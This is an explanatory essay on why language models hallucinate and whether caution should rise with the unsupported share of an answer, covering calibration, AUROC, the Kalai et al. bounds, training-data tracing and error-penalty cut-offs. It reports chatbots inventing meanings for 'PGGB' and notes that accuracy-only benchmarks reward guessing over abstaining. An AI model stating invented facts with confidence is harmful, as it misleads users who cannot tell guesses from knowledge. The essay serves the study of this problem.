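# Should an AI Be More Cautious When More of Its Answer Is Unsupported Extrapolation?

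## How language models come to state things they do not know

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text piece by piece. Some of that text is false but reads exactly like the rest, and researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", adding that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. All three answers were invented, and Claude's does not match the letters.

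PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, a film-industry body that dates from December 1999, according to its *Our History*. It is also the name of the PanGenome Graph Builder, a tool for comparing genomes that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) presented in *Building pangenome graphs*. Kalai and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek in November 2025. None of the chatbots ran a web search, which would probably have turned up one of these meanings, and none replied "I don't know" or asked which field the user had in mind. ChatGPT did hedge a little by first noting that the abbreviation has several meanings, but it then presented its invented meaning as one of the most common.

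Newer models do better. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists a lowest hallucination rate of 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Of the questions it failed to get right, the model gave a wrong answer to 4% and declined or partly answered the rest. The next lowest rate is 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Even the best models therefore still have large gaps in their knowledge, and models vary a good deal in how often they fill those gaps with wrong answers.

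### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers make a chatbot in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model receives the opening of a document, which might be a book, a news article or a forum thread, and has to predict what comes next, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in *The Persona Selection Model*. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each possible next token it computes a probability, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

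p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns higher probability to real documents (it lowers the average of −log p over the training text). This target does not measure whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text carries no true/false labels, so the model receives only examples of fluent language.

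The PGGB paper gives the example of the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". In documents, these words are followed by a date. A model that has learned this pattern but never seen Kalai's birthday does best on its training objective by spreading its probability evenly over the 365 dates. When someone runs the model, the software picks one of them, and the reader gets a grammatical, exact date with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. The spread of probabilities would show that the model was guessing, but the reader sees only the one date.

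Content of this kind is extrapolation because it goes beyond what the model reliably learned in training. It may still be true, and it is more common for some facts than others, mainly those that seldom appear in the training text. Cleaning up the data would not eliminate it. The mathematical argument by Kalai and colleagues assumes error-free training text, which can include many instances of "I don't know".

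The second phase, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it so that the replies they prefer become more probable. Marks and colleagues describe the aim as reinforcing helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies and discouraging inaccurate or harmful ones. In principle this could teach a model not to state things it does not know, but whether it does depends on details that are easy to get wrong.

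*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) shows how training can lead a model to state things it does not know. The researchers trained copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on trivia questions, some of which it could not answer beforehand. One copy was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second copy was trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third copy was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random, and its replies did not vary with familiarity. Kang and colleagues suggest that a model cannot easily learn the right answers to questions about which it has no useful background, but it can learn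 what kind of answer such questions get. It then gives that kind of answer as a "blind guess" whenever a question is unfamiliar.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding some outputs over others, works the same way in the same experiments. On multiple-choice questions with four options and a fifth for abstaining, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess averaged ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 3 = −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, since guessing then scored higher on average, and abstained when there was no penalty for doing so. Most of the tests developers use to compare models resemble the scheme that penalized abstaining, in that declining to answer earns no more than a wrong answer.

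A more recent finding is that models trained to reason at length before answering can learn their own false statements. Developers commonly reward only the final answer, so a correct answer also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning that led to it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models this way on knowledge questions and found false statements in roughly 25% to 55% of the reasoning sentences. Later in training, they tested the models on those statements with multiple-choice questions. Recall of falsehoods from rewarded reasoning had risen by 4.83 percentage points on average, against 0.17 for falsehoods from questions outside the training set. The increase was almost the same when the reasoning had later retracted the statement. The models also became less likely to abstain on these points, by 7.23%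 on average. The effect is modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal note that picking a falsehood from a list is not the same as volunteering it. Still, a model can later reproduce a guess from its reasoning much as it would a learned fact.

### One answer, many claims

Unlike the one-line answer to "PGGB", which was either right or wrong, most answers are longer and mix right and wrong claims. Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Elsa Varnholt, a botanist invented for this example, and the model writes four sentences: "Elsa Varnholt was a German botanist. Born in Leipzig in 1871, she studied in Jena. Her survey of alpine mosses appeared in 1904 and described eleven new species. She died in Dresden in 1938." These sentences contain ten claims, where a claim is one short statement that a person or program can check on its own. The table shows a made-up confidence for each claim and the verdict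 of an imaginary checker with a good reference work.

| Claim | Confidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| She was German | 0.95 | yes |
| She was a botanist | 0.95 | yes |
| Her birthplace was Leipzig | 0.80 | yes |
| Her birth year was 1871 | 0.40 | no |
| She studied in Jena | 0.70 | no |
| She wrote a survey of alpine mosses | 0.90 | yes |
| The survey appeared in 1904 | 0.55 | yes |
| It described eleven new species | 0.20 | no |
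| She died in Dresden | 0.60 | no |
| She died in 1938 | 0.50 | yes |

Six of the ten claims have support, so the answer's factual precision is 60%. A checker who judged whole sentences would pass only the first and miss that the others are partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced this way of scoring. It found that ChatGPT's sentences at the time contained 4.4 claims on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. ChatGPT's biographies had a factual precision of 58% when checked against Wikipedia.

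Checking by hand is slow, so researchers now often have another language model split answers into claims and check them. *It's All Training* (2026), for instance, splits a model's account of the Roman general Scipio Africanus into claims such as "Scipio Africanus was a Roman statesman" and marks each as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. A typical answer yields 5 to 25 claims. A claim can be inconclusive because an encyclopedia article may not mention the point, yet it lowers the score as much as a contradicted claim does. The score also weighs all claims equally, so getting Varnholt's place of death wrong lowers it as much as getting her profession wrong, which few readers would accept.

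The unsupported share is the fraction of an answer's claims that lack reliable support. If support means backing from an outside source, the share here is 0.4, which is one minus the factual precision. But support could also mean a solid basis in the model's own training, and then the share may differ. For example, if the model guessed 1938 correctly, a reference work will back the claim even though the model had no good grounds for it.

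### Confidence, calibration and ranking ability

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a claim or an answer is to be right. Researchers can ask the model for this number or compute it from the model's behaviour. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, put the same question to a model many times, group together the answers that mean the same ("Paris", "It's Paris") and take the share of the largest group. If seven of ten answers name Paris, the confidence is 0.7. This recovers some of the information that is missing from a single answer. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday, the chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement showed that it was guessing, which no single reply would have revealed.

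Calibration is the match between how confident a model is in its claims and how often they are true. If a model gives 50 claims a confidence of 0.8 and 40 of them are true, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 are true, it is overconfident. Likewise, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains about 80% of the time.

Pretraining tends to make models fairly well calibrated. A model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them could lower its training loss by moving a little probability away from its top answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training tends to make such easy improvements. In their experiments, pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Calibration broke down after post-training with reinforcement learning, and also when models reasoned step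 by step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar decline in GPT-4 after training on human feedback. A possible cause is that reward models, which score replies during such training, tend to give confident ones higher scores. The same survey reports that the confidence models express in words is mostly too high. Post-training, which makes a model useful as an assistant, can therefore make its confidence a less reliable guide to when it should be cautious.

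Ranking ability, a separate matter, is how often a true claim gets a higher confidence than a false one. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random incorrect one. The Varnholt answer has six supported and four unsupported claims, which makes 24 pairs. The supported claim has the higher confidence in 20 of them. In the other four, one of the correct dates, 1904 or 1938, ranks below Jena or Dresden. The AUROC is therefore 20/24, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

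A model can be good at ranking its claims by likelihood without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives every right answer a confidence of 100% and every wrong one 99%, which makes the ranking perfect but the calibration very poor. Six of the ten Varnholt claims are true, so a model that gave each of them a confidence of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated, but its numbers would not help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones. Ranking ability is enough for deleting the weakest three claims in an answer, but deleting every claim less than 75% likely to be true requires accurate probabilities.

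Servajean and Servajean warn that a model's AUROC depends partly on how good the model is at the underlying task, so a higher score than another model's does not necessarily mean better self-assessment.

### What caution can look like

Once a model has some sign that part of an answer is extrapolation, it can respond in several ways. For the Varnholt biography they would be:

- declining, by replying that it has no reliable information about her;
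- deleting a claim, such as the eleven species, and keeping the rest;
- making a claim less specific, so that "in 1871" becomes "in the later nineteenth century";
- stating a confidence, in words or as a number, next to the doubtful claim;
- looking the matter up in a search engine or a database before answering;
- writing less from the start, perhaps two sentences on her nationality and work.

Like looking things up, asking the user for context gives the model information it lacks. For "PGGB", the most useful reply would have been "In film or in genetics?", but the model did not get as far as asking.

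Declining to answer loses the six sound claims along with the four bad ones. Deleting claims or making them vaguer keeps more of the answer, but depends on the model picking the right claims. With the confidences in the table, it would drop the correct 1938 before the incorrect Jena. Stating a confidence leaves the decision to the reader, and its usefulness depends on how well calibrated it is. A search takes time and may find nothing. Writing less can make a model look better in tests than it is because, as Min and colleagues point out, factual precision doesn't account for what an answer leaves out.

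Should an AI become more cautious as the unsupported share of its answer rises? Suppose two biographies make ten claims each, with one unsupported claim in the first and seven in the second. Caution partly increases almost automatically, because a rule that deletes every claim below a fixed confidence will cut more from the second biography, provided the confidence estimates are reasonably accurate. It is harder to settle whether the high unsupported share is itself a reason to go further, by doubting the three claims that still look sound or declining to write the biography at all.

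## What counts as going beyond well-learned knowledge

Whether a biography with seven unsupported claims calls for more caution than a biography with one depends on what "unsupported" means. It can mean that a claim has little backing in the model's training data, that the model has low confidence in it, that no reference supports it, or that it is false. The same claim often fits several of these definitions, because a model tends to have low confidence about facts that few documents mention, and its guesses about them are mostly wrong. But for any two of the definitions, a claim can fit one and not the other.

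| Claim | Well backed in the training data? | Model sure? | Reference supports it? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa Varnholt died in 1938 (a lucky guess) | no | no | yes | yes |
| 48,213 + 90,574 = 138,787 | no | yes | yes (a calculator) | yes |
| The latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo (from a model whose training data end in 2023) | yes | yes | no | no |
| The band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club was Oasis (from a model that struggles to recall it) | yes | no | yes | yes |
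| A private person's birthday, guessed correctly | no | no | no | yes |

The Olympics case comes from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests. The answer "Tokyo" became out of date when Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it agrees with the model's training data. Bang and colleagues call this a failure of factuality. They reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or with text the user supplied, such as a description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also defines hallucination relative to training data. Under its definition, a correct fact that appears only in a model's pretraining data counts as a hallucination relative to its fine-tuning data. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, use the word for plausible falsehoods.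 Two papers can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same answers and both be correct.

A model may fail to recall a fact even when its training data contains it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the text that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not directly know. How often a fact appears in training is also an imperfect guide to whether a model knows it. According to *LMEnt* (2025), language models forget some facts that appear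 more than a thousand times in a stretch of training and learn others that appear ten times or fewer.

A model's certainty is also an unreliable guide to whether its answer is correct. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can state a falsehood with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of errors made despite correct knowledge were highly certain, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. It also found many correct answers with low certainty.

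### Generating valid text and judging it

To show that error-free training text does not prevent falsehoods, Kalai and colleagues link writing valid statements to the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Now set a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked evenly at random. A language model can take this test without further training because it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise labels it an error. The theorem is then

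error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is an error. The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives the same texts.

The proof treats the model's two possible mistakes on the test separately. The first is labeling an error as valid. Errors make up half the test in equal shares, so each one accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it. The model labels a text valid only if its probability of generating that text is above 1/|E|, so it generates this error more than twice as often as the error appears in the test.

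In the second case, the model labels some valid texts as errors. If these texts have a total probability q in the training distribution, they make up q/2 of the test. The model gives texts below the threshold a total probability within δ of q. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so errors get at least q − |V|/|E| − δ. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

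We can check the theorem with a single birthday. One of 365 dates is correct, and a model that was never trained on that birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It labels the 364 wrong dates correctly but mislabels the true one, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is ½. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

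The theorem holds for any model, but its bound is informative only when δ is small. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and its large δ makes the bound zero or negative. Pretraining tends to keep δ small for the same reason it tends to calibrate a model's confidence. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all texts above the threshold up or down together would lower the training loss.

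### Facts that appear once

The size of the bound depends on how hard the validity test is. The test is easy for spelling because a model can learn the pattern. Kalai and colleagues call facts without a pattern "arbitrary facts." They assume that each question about such facts has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of all other questions. Under this assumption, knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help a model guess the next one. They also count "I don't know" as a valid reply.

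Their second bound uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays.

Facts that appear only once in a model's training data can be used to estimate how many facts it has never seen. The method is Alan Turing's, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next item in a sample will be of a new kind, now called the missing mass, as the share of items so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. Suppose a training set has ten mentions of birthdays: six of Einstein's, two of Marie Curie's, and one each for two people with a single obituary. The singleton rate is 2/10, so about 20% of further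 mentions should concern someone new. A calibrated pretrained model gives birthdays for such people as often as its training text does, and nearly all of them are wrong. Its errors therefore fall mainly on facts it has never seen.

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, so a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The formula's correction terms can lower this bound substantially. If δ is zero, the formula guarantees an error rate of about 19% with a billion training examples but only about 8% with a million. Country capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

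This bound applies only if the training text is free of errors, the questions come up as often in use as in training, and the facts are truly arbitrary. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined an earlier version of the bound, by Kalai and Vempala, and found that calibration matters less than it seems. If a model produces any statements outside its training data, some of them will very probably be false, and more data alone does not prevent this. But their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A "fact" in this setting is just a statement that the source of the training text could have produced, so no unseen statement can follow from the ones the model has seen, and all extrapolation is guesswork by assumption.

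The bound also describes models as they are after pretraining. If post-training then teaches a model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing, its errors fall and δ grows. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model that does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Its confidence can still be well calibrated, because δ concerns how often the model generates certain texts. A model that declines to name a birthday can still be right to give its best guess a confidence of 1/365, but it needs new data or a search to find the birthday.

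A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Academic works tend to appear repeatedly, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' references, yet language models have often invented citations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may be because the network stores titles less well than a database would.

### Tests of the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the earlier version of the bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first used very simple models that choose each entry in a list based only on the entry before it. Each list gave an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which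 also rose.

They then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Data with fewer one-off biographies again led to fewer false statements. Miao and Kearns also deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating some examples. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training, the smallest model's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. They think the model became overconfident about the repeated examples and produced doubtful statements less often. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition raised the hallucination rate, and only early repetition lowered it, by 8% to 10%. The experiments support the direction of the relationship but not an exact formula, since the coefficients varied considerably between models, and none of the models was large.

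Even if the bound is right on average, it helps little in finding the wrong claims in a particular answer. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often the word sequences in each question and answer occur in the 1.3 trillion tokens of public training data for RedPajama, a family of small models. On open questions, the counts for the question separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The probability the model gave to its own answer did better, and adding the counts improved it modestly. Very common phrases were often wrong answers, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memorized or stock wording.

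### Learned rules and arbitrary facts

The sum in the table probably doesn't appear in any training text, but a model that has learned to add can get it right. Kalai and Vempala call facts like this systematic because they follow from rules, and they call facts like birthdays arbitrary. A model that has read neither answer can therefore work out the sum but has to guess the birthday.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) found traces of this difference in training data. The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had carried more or less weight in training. For two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The answer appeared in the 500 most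 influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others, and many of the top documents explained how to calculate a slope, so the models seem to have learned a procedure rather than a list of results.

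New mathematics is a harder case. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of its Astra model. One result is a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settles a central question in group theory, the branch of algebra that studies symmetry. Nobody had proved this before, so the proof could not have been in the training data or any reference work. The claim is still reliable because the model also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's proof that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids can break down was checked in the same way, which Scientific American said "all but guarantees its correctness".

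A model's extrapolations from a rule deserve trust only if it can apply the rule accurately. Counting the letters in a word is as systematic as addition, but Kalai and colleagues list it among the tasks that models get wrong. Models make these mistakes because they process text in tokens rather than letters.

Scientific conjectures are less predictable than sums but more predictable than birthdays. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It adds a "frontier" of candidates that the training data make plausible but don't settle. If a model's frontier candidates have an average probability γ of being true, it will produce, on average, γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood at γ = 0.5, and one per four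 falsehoods at γ = 0.2.

Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects. They counted how many proposals exactly matched results that postdated the models' training. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more matches. The same statistic therefore predicts both invented birthdays and useful conjectures, and a model that never went beyond its data would produce neither.

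Familiar claims can also be false. Many people believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and a model's training data will include many texts that mention this idea, some debunking it and others repeating it as fact. Under the definition in *HalluLens*, a model that repeats the claim is not hallucinating, because part of its training data supports it, but a reader who believes the answer is still misinformed.

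### Tracing answers to training data

If thin support in the training data were a good reason for caution, we would want to measure that support for each claim. Several tools are now designed to connect a model's output to its training data, but most need access to that data, which many companies keep private.

The most direct method is to search the training data for the same words the model used. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, for the longest passages that match the model's answer word for word. It keeps the most distinctive matches, judged by their length and the rarity of their words, and shows up to ten documents for each, on average in under five seconds. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the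 tool found that phrase in the training data. The user could then open the source web page and judge how trustworthy it was.

Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. A matching document may deny the claim or discuss something else. A missing match also shows little, because the same fact may appear in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did poorly on code passages longer than 15 tokens, since each renamed variable breaks an exact match.

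Influence functions can find a connection even where the wording differs, but the text they find often doesn't state the fact. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences behind particular facts, then checked whether influence functions led back to those sentences. They looked only at facts that the model learned from the full data but not from the reduced data. With Wikipedia as training data, 66% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for influence named just one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% named both. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) had earlier found that a method good at finding influential examples was worse than ordinary text search at finding examples that state the fact.

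Establishing that a fact is absent from the training data is even harder. *Rewriting History* (2025) removed passages that mention both parts of a fact from recent training batches. Models still learned many of these facts, scoring 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points higher than they would by always giving the most common answer. They stopped learning the facts only when all mentions of the things involved were removed. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result for Persian. After sentences that mention both parts of a fact were removed, a model still predicted many of the facts correctly in Persian, including some it got wrong in English.

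*DebugLM* (2026) describes a newer approach to tracing, in which the model itself learns from tagged training data to name the dataset behind an answer. This could help developers find the source of an unwanted behavior, but a dataset's name does not show whether a particular claim is well supported.

Tracing can therefore show where a phrase occurs and which texts may have shaped an answer, but it cannot yet reliably count the answer's unsupported claims.

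### Which meaning could justify caution

The fact that a claim has little support in the training data is, on its own, a poor reason for caution. A model that avoided all such claims would withhold the new sum and the new theorem but repeat the misconception about the brain. A model also can't consult a list of its training data when it answers, although it may have internal signals of how familiar a subject is.

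Caution is meant to prevent false claims, but falsehood can't be the trigger for it, because nobody has checked the claim yet when the model has to decide whether to be cautious. A reference can help if the model can search for one, but a claim's absence from it proves little, as the private birthday example shows.

The remaining criterion is the model's uncertainty, but a feeling of sureness, or a number that stands in for one, is not enough, because models make some errors with high certainty. The model's confidence must also be well calibrated for the kind of claim it is making. A claim has reliable support if the model reached it in a way that usually gives true results. For example, it may have recalled a well-learned fact, applied a rule it has mastered, or checked the claim against a source or with a program such as Lean. A claim lacks reliable support if the model filled in a detail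 that isn't determined by anything it learned or looked up.

Uncertainty in this sense misses misconceptions that a model repeats confidently. Only outside evidence or better training would catch those. This uncertainty is also harder to observe than whether a claim agrees with a reference work, so most experiments report factual precision instead.

Going beyond well-learned knowledge also comes in degrees, so the unsupported share of an answer depends on the confidence cut-off. If the confidences in the Varnholt biography were well calibrated, six of the ten claims would lack reliable support at a cut-off of 0.75, but only two would at 0.5. The right cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong claim would do.

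## The argument that caution should rise with the unsupported share

The argument that a model should grow more cautious as the unsupported share of its answer rises has four premises:

1. Extrapolated claims are wrong more often than well-supported ones.
2. Readers cannot tell which claims are extrapolations.
3. The model can estimate what share of its answer they make up.
4. The added caution costs less than the errors it prevents.

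If all four premises hold, the model has information about its errors that the reader lacks, and acting on it does more good than harm. But each premise has exceptions, and someone could accept all four and still think a model should be cautious only about its weak claims.

### Objections to the premises

Whether extrapolations are wrong more often depends on what counts as an extrapolation. If the word covers only claims without reliable support, such as guessed birthdays, the premise is true almost by definition. The third premise then becomes the difficult one, because the model has to recognize these claims as it writes. If the word covers everything absent from the training data, including new sums, the premise could be false. Researchers could test this broader version by comparing error rates for claims of one type, such as dates of death, that appear in the training data often, once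 or never.

Readers can sometimes spot a guess. Claude's expansion of "PGGB" did not match the letters, and regular users may learn to distrust exact dates about obscure people. In these cases a warning adds little, and deleting the claim removes something readers could have weighed themselves. But the premise only requires readers to be worse than the model at telling true claims from false ones. An experiment could measure this by asking people to rate how likely claims are to be true, using claims a checker has already judged, and comparing the AUROC of their ratings with that of the model's confidences. People who ask about a subject because they know nothing about it would probably do badly.

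The model's estimate may be poor. Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 short factual questions, and in some runs told them how much credit they would get for declining. If declining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The models declined more often when the credit was higher. Yet at both 75% and 90% credit, all four would have scored better by declining every question, because fewer than 75% (or 90%) of the answers they gave were right.

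Estimating the share of unsupported claims is easier than identifying them, because errors in the model's confidence in individual claims can cancel out in an average. But they cancel only if some confidences are too high and others too low, and overconfidence pushes them all up. The direct test is to compare, over many answers, the share a model predicts with the share a checker finds.

The harms of caution are easy to miss because readers can't notice the absence of a true claim they never received. Someone who gets no answer may turn to a worse source, and someone who sees a warning on every answer may stop reading warnings. The same experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives some idea of how many correct answers are lost in avoiding wrong ones. They had each model answer a question twice and judge whether its two answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if the two agreed and declined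 otherwise. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the scores Kalai and colleagues report with and without a penalty.

| Model | Right answers, without and with the check | Wrong answers, without and with the check | Error penalty at which the check breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | about 0.5 |
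| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | about 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | about 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | about 0.3 |

The error penalty, L, is the number of points lost for a wrong answer when a right answer earns 1 and no answer earns 0. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per hundred questions, so it raises the score when L exceeds 10/19. For all four models, the check was worth using if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good, ignoring that it takes three calls to the model instead of one.

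This is good evidence for the fourth premise on hard questions. Easy questions would leave fewer errors to remove, so the trade-off could go the other way. Each answer also contained roughly one claim, so the experiment supports caution about a doubtful claim but does not show whether doubtful claims justify caution about the other claims in the same answer.

### Three measures of error

To see what a high share might add, we need to separate it from two other quantities. Suppose an answer makes n claims with well-calibrated confidences p₁ to pₙ. The chance that claim i is false is 1 − pᵢ, which gives

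expected number false = (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)

expected share false = expected number false / n

chance of at least one error = 1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Now take two answers. Answer A has eight claims at 0.98 and two at 0.5. Answer B has forty claims, all at 0.97.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share false | 11.6% | 3% |
| Expected number false | 1.16 | 1.2 |
| Chance of at least one error | 79% | 70% |

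A's unsupported share is almost four times B's, yet a reader should expect about one false claim in each answer. The model would be far more careful with A if its caution depended on the share, but would treat both answers alike if it depended on the expected number of false claims.

The expected share of false claims also differs from the unsupported share, which counts only claims below some cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.75, A's unsupported share is 20% and B's is zero, even though B probably contains slightly more errors. The unsupported share leaves out smaller doubts about claims above the cut-off, which add up when there are many of them.

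Any measure based on shares has a further drawback, which is that padding lowers it. Adding thirty easy claims at 0.98 to answer A would cut its expected share false to 4.4% while raising the expected number false to 1.76. A developer who rewarded low shares might therefore get longer answers with more errors in them. (How the share changes with length in practice is a separate, empirical question.)

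The first two formulas hold however the errors are related. The third multiplies the confidences together, which is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that one claim being false doesn't change the chance that any other is false. Without this assumption, the chance of an error in B could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. It would be 3% if all forty claims were true or false together, and 100% if the errors were spread out so that every answer of this kind had at least one. For A, the range is 50% to 100%.

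### When a claim is worth making

The error penalty also determines when a single claim is worth making. A claim with confidence p earns 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, while leaving it out earns 0. The model should make the claim if

p − L(1 − p) > 0, or equivalently p > L/(1 + L)

The cut-off is 0.5 when L = 1, 0.75 when L = 3 and 0.9 when L = 9. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an input, and Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole answers from language models. The reasoning also applies to individual claims, as long as the value of an answer is the sum of the values of its claims.

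At L = 3, each of A's strong claims is worth 0.98 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.92 points, and each weak one is worth 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1. The model should therefore drop the two weak claims and keep the other eight. This raises the value of the answer from 5.36 to 7.36 points. It also cuts the expected share of false claims to 2% and the chance of at least one error to 15%. The model should keep every claim in answer B, since each is worth 0.88 points. It would start dropping them only if L rose above 32.

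In tests that count only right answers, L is zero, so the cut-off is zero and every guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues point to OpenAI's o4-mini, which answered nearly all the questions on the same test and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

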